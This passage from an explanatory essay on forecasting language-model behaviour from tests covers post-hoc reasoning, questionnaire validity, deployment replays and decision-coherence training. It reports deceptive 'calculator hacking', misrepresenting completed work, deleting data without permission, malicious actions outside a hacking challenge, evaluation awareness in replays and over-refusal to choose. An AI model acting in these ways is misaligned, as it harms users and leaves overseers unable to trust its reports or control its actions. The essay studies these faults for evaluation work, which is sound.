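A model's written reasoning can show which facts it noticed, whether it calculated, and what it assumed. Opus 5's replies about the pension fund, for example, contained different assumptions about the return the fund needed. A tester could state the required return in the prompt and check whether the choices then agree.

But a model may choose first and explain afterwards. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers. When asked in a multiple-choice question for the probability that a worker called Sam had anxiety, the model gave the right answer, 11%, with near certainty. In a conversation based on the same statistics, it named anxiety as Sam's most likely condition and began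 to justify this. It then correctly calculated probabilities of 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety. Because the model made this calculation after giving its answer, the calculation could not have produced the answer.

Reasoning before the choice is more informative, but asking for it can change the choice. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round of the named Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered directly but defected almost every time when it reasoned first, so its reasoning can't explain its direct answers. The prompt also stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium, which may have influenced the reasoning. Reasoning that comes first can also mislead, as it did with the biased estimates in *Value Leakage*.

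The best check of a stated reason is to change something the reasoning mentions. If Opus justifies a safe choice by citing the harm to teachers, the tester can add insurance that fully protects them. If the choice stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the one that mattered.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The four versions of Ruth's problem distinguish the effect of extra information from the other explanations. To distinguish recognition from calculation, a tester could change the payoffs in a famous problem and in an unfamiliar one with the same structure. A model that recites a remembered answer will go wrong only in the famous problem, while a model that calculates will adapt to the new payoffs in both.

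Researchers could test the learned-associations explanation by changing the training text, as Lampinen and colleagues propose. A developer could train two small models on the same text, but add many valid arguments with absurd premises for one of them. If Bertolazzi and colleagues' conjecture is right, the model trained on the added arguments should confuse validity with plausibility less. The same method could test decisions. For example, a developer could vary how often business rivals cooperate in the training text, then give both models a Prisoner's Dilemma between two companies.

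To test whether later training causes the shift, the tester needs the same model at several stages, from the first version, which only predicts text, to the finished assistant. If the difference between the bare problem and the story appears only after safety training, that training is the likely cause. Early versions often fail to follow instructions, so the tester would have to compare the probabilities they assign to each answer rather than ask them to choose.

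Researchers can show that a particular representation affects a model's choice by changing the model's internal activity, as long as they check that the change did what they intended. A representation of the story's setting should affect the choice if learned associations explain the shifts, and a representation of the problem's name should affect it if textbook recognition does.

No published study seems to have run all these tests on one current model. Outsiders can change the facts and payoffs for any model they can query, but for the leading closed models, only the developers have access to the earlier versions, the training text and the internal activity.

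## Predicting behaviour in use from questionnaire answers

A developer who wants to know how a model will behave with customers can't read this directly off a questionnaire. It takes three inferences:

1. *From answers to a tendency.* The model picks the safe option in most items, so the tester concludes that it tends to play safe. This fails if its answers depend on the order of the options, on whether it may reply "it depends", or on what it thinks the item is measuring.
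2. *From the tendency to other situations.* The tester expects the model to play safe in cases that the questionnaire left out. This fails if a higher stake, a new setting or a different role changes its choices.
3. *From those situations to use.* The tester assumes that people will bring the model roughly the mix of situations that the questionnaire covered.

A model's behaviour can change considerably with its role alone. *Your LLM, Your Style* compares 20 tendencies across four kinds of prompt, including ones where the model decides for itself, advises someone or carries out a task. For the same model and tendency, the highest and lowest of the four results were 23.4 percentage points apart on average. The models' questionnaire scores differed from their average behaviour by about as much, 22.7 points. Even a perfect measurement of how a model gives advice could therefore be far off as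 an estimate of how it carries out tasks.

### Accurate answers in the wrong proportions

The third inference can fail even if every answer is accurate. Suppose the firm that sells advice software to small businesses tests its model on equal numbers of questions about legal disputes, loans and advertising, but its customers mostly ask about disputes.

| Domain | Model picks the safe option | Share of questionnaire | Share of use |
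|---|---|---|---|
| Legal disputes | 90% | 1/3 | 80% |
| Loans | 50% | 1/3 | 10% |
| Advertising | 10% | 1/3 | 10% |

The overall rate is the average across domains, weighted by their shares:

Questionnaire: (90 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 50%
Use: 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 78%

A longer questionnaire with the same mix of questions would only make the 50% estimate more precise. If the firm knows what its customers ask about, it can reweight the results to match. For a customer whose questions are 80% about advertising and 10% about each of the other two kinds, the same three rates give 22%.

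Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the model picks the safe option in 90% of questions about disputes but in only 55% of real disputes. The rate in use is then 0.8 × 55% + 5% + 1% = 50%, which matches the questionnaire's overall rate even though both its rate for disputes and its mix of domains were wrong. One successful forecast is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

### Checks from surveys about cleaner rivers

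Economists often ask people what they would pay for things that no shop sells, such as cleaner rivers. There is no true price to compare the answers with, so economists have developed other ways to judge whether the answers are credible. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these checks to language models.

| Check | What it asks about a model | Does it carry over? |
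|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the item pose the intended question, or could the model be recalling a published answer? | Yes |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change with what should matter, in the right direction, and ignore the rest? | Yes, unchanged |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts and formats lead to the same conclusion? | Yes |
| Reliability | Do results survive reruns and new versions of the model? | Yes, and reruns are cheap |
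| Criterion validity | Does the model do what it says when it acts? | Not directly |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the format reward telling users what they want to hear? | Not directly |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when it believes the stakes are real? | Not directly |

The last three checks assume a respondent with something at stake. A household that may have to pay a new tax has a reason to answer carefully if it believes the survey could affect policy. A model won't pay the tax whatever the outcome, so testers can't rely on the design of the question and have to test how the model reacts. Alexander and Kling connect incentive compatibility with sycophancy, and consequentiality with evaluation awareness.

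In a demonstration of the framework, six models received a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes for five years. The improvement, the region, the household's income and the tax all varied, giving 16,200 votes in total. Casting the model as an adviser makes failures easier to judge, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement than for a smaller one has made a mistake, while a person who would do so may just be confused.

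The most basic test is whether support falls as the tax rises. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's share of yes votes fell to 0% and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell to 8% at the highest tax, $3,000 a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs, whatever the tax, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Most of the votes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini can't be used to estimate what the improvement is worth.

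Advice should also depend on the size of the good. Cleaning up the whole region includes cleaning up the household's own watershed, so it should be worth at least as much. Sonnet 5 and Terra met this condition in every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower value on the whole region in five of eight comparisons. People might not meet it either. In the original survey, the average values were slightly lower for the region than for the local watershed, though the differences were within the margin of error.

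The results were worse when Alexander and Kling changed the format. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, although it had always recommended that a poorer household vote yes at $3,000. Even among the newest models, Sonnet 5's valuations were about four times as high as people's, and Terra's were about six times as high.

Passing these tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but they could still be wrong. As Alexander and Kling acknowledge, a model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places. For forecasting, the framework is most useful for the first inference. A tester could apply it to Ruth's case by raising the settlement offer from $20,000 to $60,000. If the model's advice never changes, the tester can't infer a certainty equivalent from its answers. Even if the advice changes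 as it should, the tester still doesn't know what the model would do as an agent with authority to accept the offer.

### Items closer to the task

A tester can strengthen the second inference by pairing each bare item with a realistic one, as in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* and the work of Taubenfeld and colleagues. In both studies, responses to the bare or general items often predicted responses to the realistic ones poorly, so pairing mainly shows which domains need their own measurements. The Rethink Priorities researchers also warn that even their full set of choices may not predict riskier behaviour by agents, such as breaking safety rules.

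Another remedy is to ask about one specific behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that such questions predicted behaviour fairly well on average within one conversation, but the results varied widely between models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was −0.53 overall and −0.73 for honesty, so its stated intentions tended to predict the opposite of what it did. A developer would have to check the questions against the particular model's behaviour before relying on them.

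Testers can also replace the questionnaire with realistic cases from the intended domain. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real requests from chatbot logs, advice forums and advice columns. Each request had five possible replies, and ratings by 681 people had linked many of the replies to particular values or personality traits. The researchers scored eight open models by the probability each model assigned to each reply.

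Two standard values questionnaires gave similar rankings of the values, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two Big Five trait questionnaires agreed at 0.77. Questionnaire answers correlated with responses to the realistic cases at only about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for traits. This seems to be partly because it is obvious what the questionnaire items measure. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide this, the models answered less consistently across items about the same value or trait.

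These results count against the standard questionnaires, but they don't show that the realistic cases predict behaviour in use. The models scored replies that someone else had written, and Song and colleagues didn't compare those scores with what the models wrote to actual users.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested four versions of a customer service agent on simulated customers and compared their scores with those from real conversations. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.74. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. The customer wrote at most 50 words in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

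### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get the right mix of situations is to take them from real use. OpenAI researchers described this approach in a 2025 blog post, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well it forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast, and after release the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations.

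OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests its forecasting method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a fault is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

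When the rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of prohibited content that OpenAI's existing tests also cover, replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. The table shows how often the replay came closer to the true rate than a rival forecast did.

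| Rival forecast | Faults included | Replay was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests with difficult prompts | Prohibited content | 6 of 9 |
| Same rate as the previous model | All | 11 of 20 |
| Same rate as the previous model | Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 8 of 11 |
| Same rate as the previous model | Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |

Overall, replays were not reliably better than assuming that nothing would change. They did better for faults whose rates changed a lot, but nobody knows before release which faults those will be. Still, developers can use replays to find new problems, which they can never do with a forecast of no change.

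Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Some faults are much more common than others in every model, so even a forecast of no change would probably correlate highly. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also an imperfect test, because although the researchers finalized them before looking at the results, they used a method they had updated after the model's release.

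The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those of its predecessor. Any difference between the two replays comes from the change in conversations. If GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the replay of its own conversations than it did in real use, the replay was imperfect. The imperfect replay accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. As in the firm's example, the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled each other.

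The third inference was therefore fairly reliable between successive versions of the same product. But most users presumably kept asking for similar things, so this is weak evidence that it would hold for a model moved from general chat to insurance claims. Rates can also drift without a new release. The rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

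Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for six faults connected with agent work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed, than for the other faults. WildChat contains very little agent work.

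### Agent tasks and rare failures

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step may depend on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

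OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last turn of every task. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But both figures come from replays, so they don't show whether Astra's rate in actual use matched the forecast.

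Astra also seems to have noticed the simulation more often than Sol did. Its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. In ordinary chat, GPT-5.2 had classified 5.1% of replays as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%), and nearly 100% of traditional tests. For Astra, OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge picked the simulated continuation as real 42.6% of the time. But the judge was Sol, and Astra may notice things that Sol misses. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

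Other developers use parts of this approach. An Anthropic system card includes a test for destructive actions that replays transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested when it is given safety tests and when it is given ordinary users' prompts. The rates were similar except in tests that try to trick Beam into breaking its rules, though this check misses any awareness that Beam doesn't mention.

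Replays of ordinary work reveal very little about rare situations. OpenAI estimates that its chat replays can't measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The Astra system card shows how much results depend on the situation tested. Severe flags appeared in 0.063% of the replayed coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking challenges that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. A company that mostly writes ordinary software should therefore give more weight to the replays, while one that runs hacking exercises should be more concerned about the 12% rate.

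Developers can also build tests from past failures. OpenAI reports that improving a long-running model on such tests led to safer behaviour in production. It gives no figures, and it changed the model's monitoring at the same time, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

### Training one rule in eight framings

A developer could train a model to decide by the same rule however someone describes the problem, instead of improving the test. The model's answers to bare questionnaire items would then better predict its decisions in realistic situations. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried this with six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*.

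Each problem describes a case, such as a student who has failed every course, and asks whether to act or hold back. As with the doctor's decision to diagnose, acting is correct when the probability exceeds a threshold set by the costs of the two possible mistakes. If needless tutoring costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, tutoring is correct when the probability of dropout exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The researchers expressed the same thresholds in eight framings of four types: protective measures, bets or trades that offset a loss, choices between a certain and an uncertain payment, and bare ratios of costs or rewards. During training, the correct action always followed from the model's own estimate of the probability, so the models learned to act consistently with their estimates, which were not necessarily accurate.

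Before training, the models contradicted the probability they had just stated in a quarter to half of their decisions when they answered without written reasoning. Training reduced these errors in every model. For five of the six, the error rate in unfamiliar subject areas was within three percentage points of the rate in familiar ones. The models did worse with unfamiliar framings, and still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when training had left out that whole type of framing.

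Models trained to write out the calculation did best overall. The three strongest made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions under familiar framings. But when the type of framing was new, three of the six did worse than they had before training, when they were only told to reason step by step. They had learned partly a rule for decisions and partly how to read particular descriptions. Testers would still have to check such a model on each new type of framing, which the training was supposed to make unnecessary.

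Yamin and colleagues also studied problems that left out one or both costs and included an irrelevant detail instead, such as how long the tutoring takes. The correct response is to say what is missing and not decide. When untrained models answered directly, they identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85% to 99.7%. But when the information was complete, the models that had learned this were worse at making the decision. The researchers therefore used one model to check the information and another to decide. For five of the six models, this combination handled 88% to 99% of problems correctly.

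This ability matters for cases like Ruth's, where nobody has stated what late wages would cost. The main experiments are simpler, with only two actions and two stated costs, so no other detail is relevant. The largest model has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, which Yamin and colleagues note are already fairly coherent. It is unclear whether the training would improve leading models.

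### Predictable choices and appropriate ones

The more a model's choices vary with context, the harder they are to predict from a controlled test. The Rethink Priorities researchers therefore suggest that users who want predictable behaviour in new settings pick a model whose attitude to risk hardly changes between domains, and that users who want flexibility pick one whose attitude changes more.

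However, a model that chooses the safe option equally often in every domain can be wrong in some of them. In the firm's example, suppose that 90%, 50% and 10% are the right rates, because losing a legal dispute can ruin a small business while a failed advertisement rarely does. A model that picks the safe option half the time in every domain is easy to predict, since any mix of questions gives 50%, but it picks that option 40 percentage points too rarely in disputes and 40 points too often in advertising.

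GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to a few bare gambles predict most of its choices. But the researchers found it surprisingly insensitive even to legal and ethical constraints, which a careful adviser would consider. They worry that the newest models are moving towards two extremes, either ignoring everything except the numbers or, like Claude Opus 5.5, often refusing to choose.

Choices that depend on context can still be predictable if a tester can identify the relevant facts. Suppose a model tells clients to settle whenever losing would leave them unable to pay wages, and otherwise follows expected value. How often it recommends settling will differ from one client to the next, but anyone who knows a client's finances can forecast it.

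The firm could therefore replace the word "risk-neutral" in its documentation with a separate rate for each domain, measured with and without urgent bills. Each customer could then make a forecast by weighting the rates according to the mix of cases it expects to send. The firm would still need to compare these forecasts with the advice its model gives, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.
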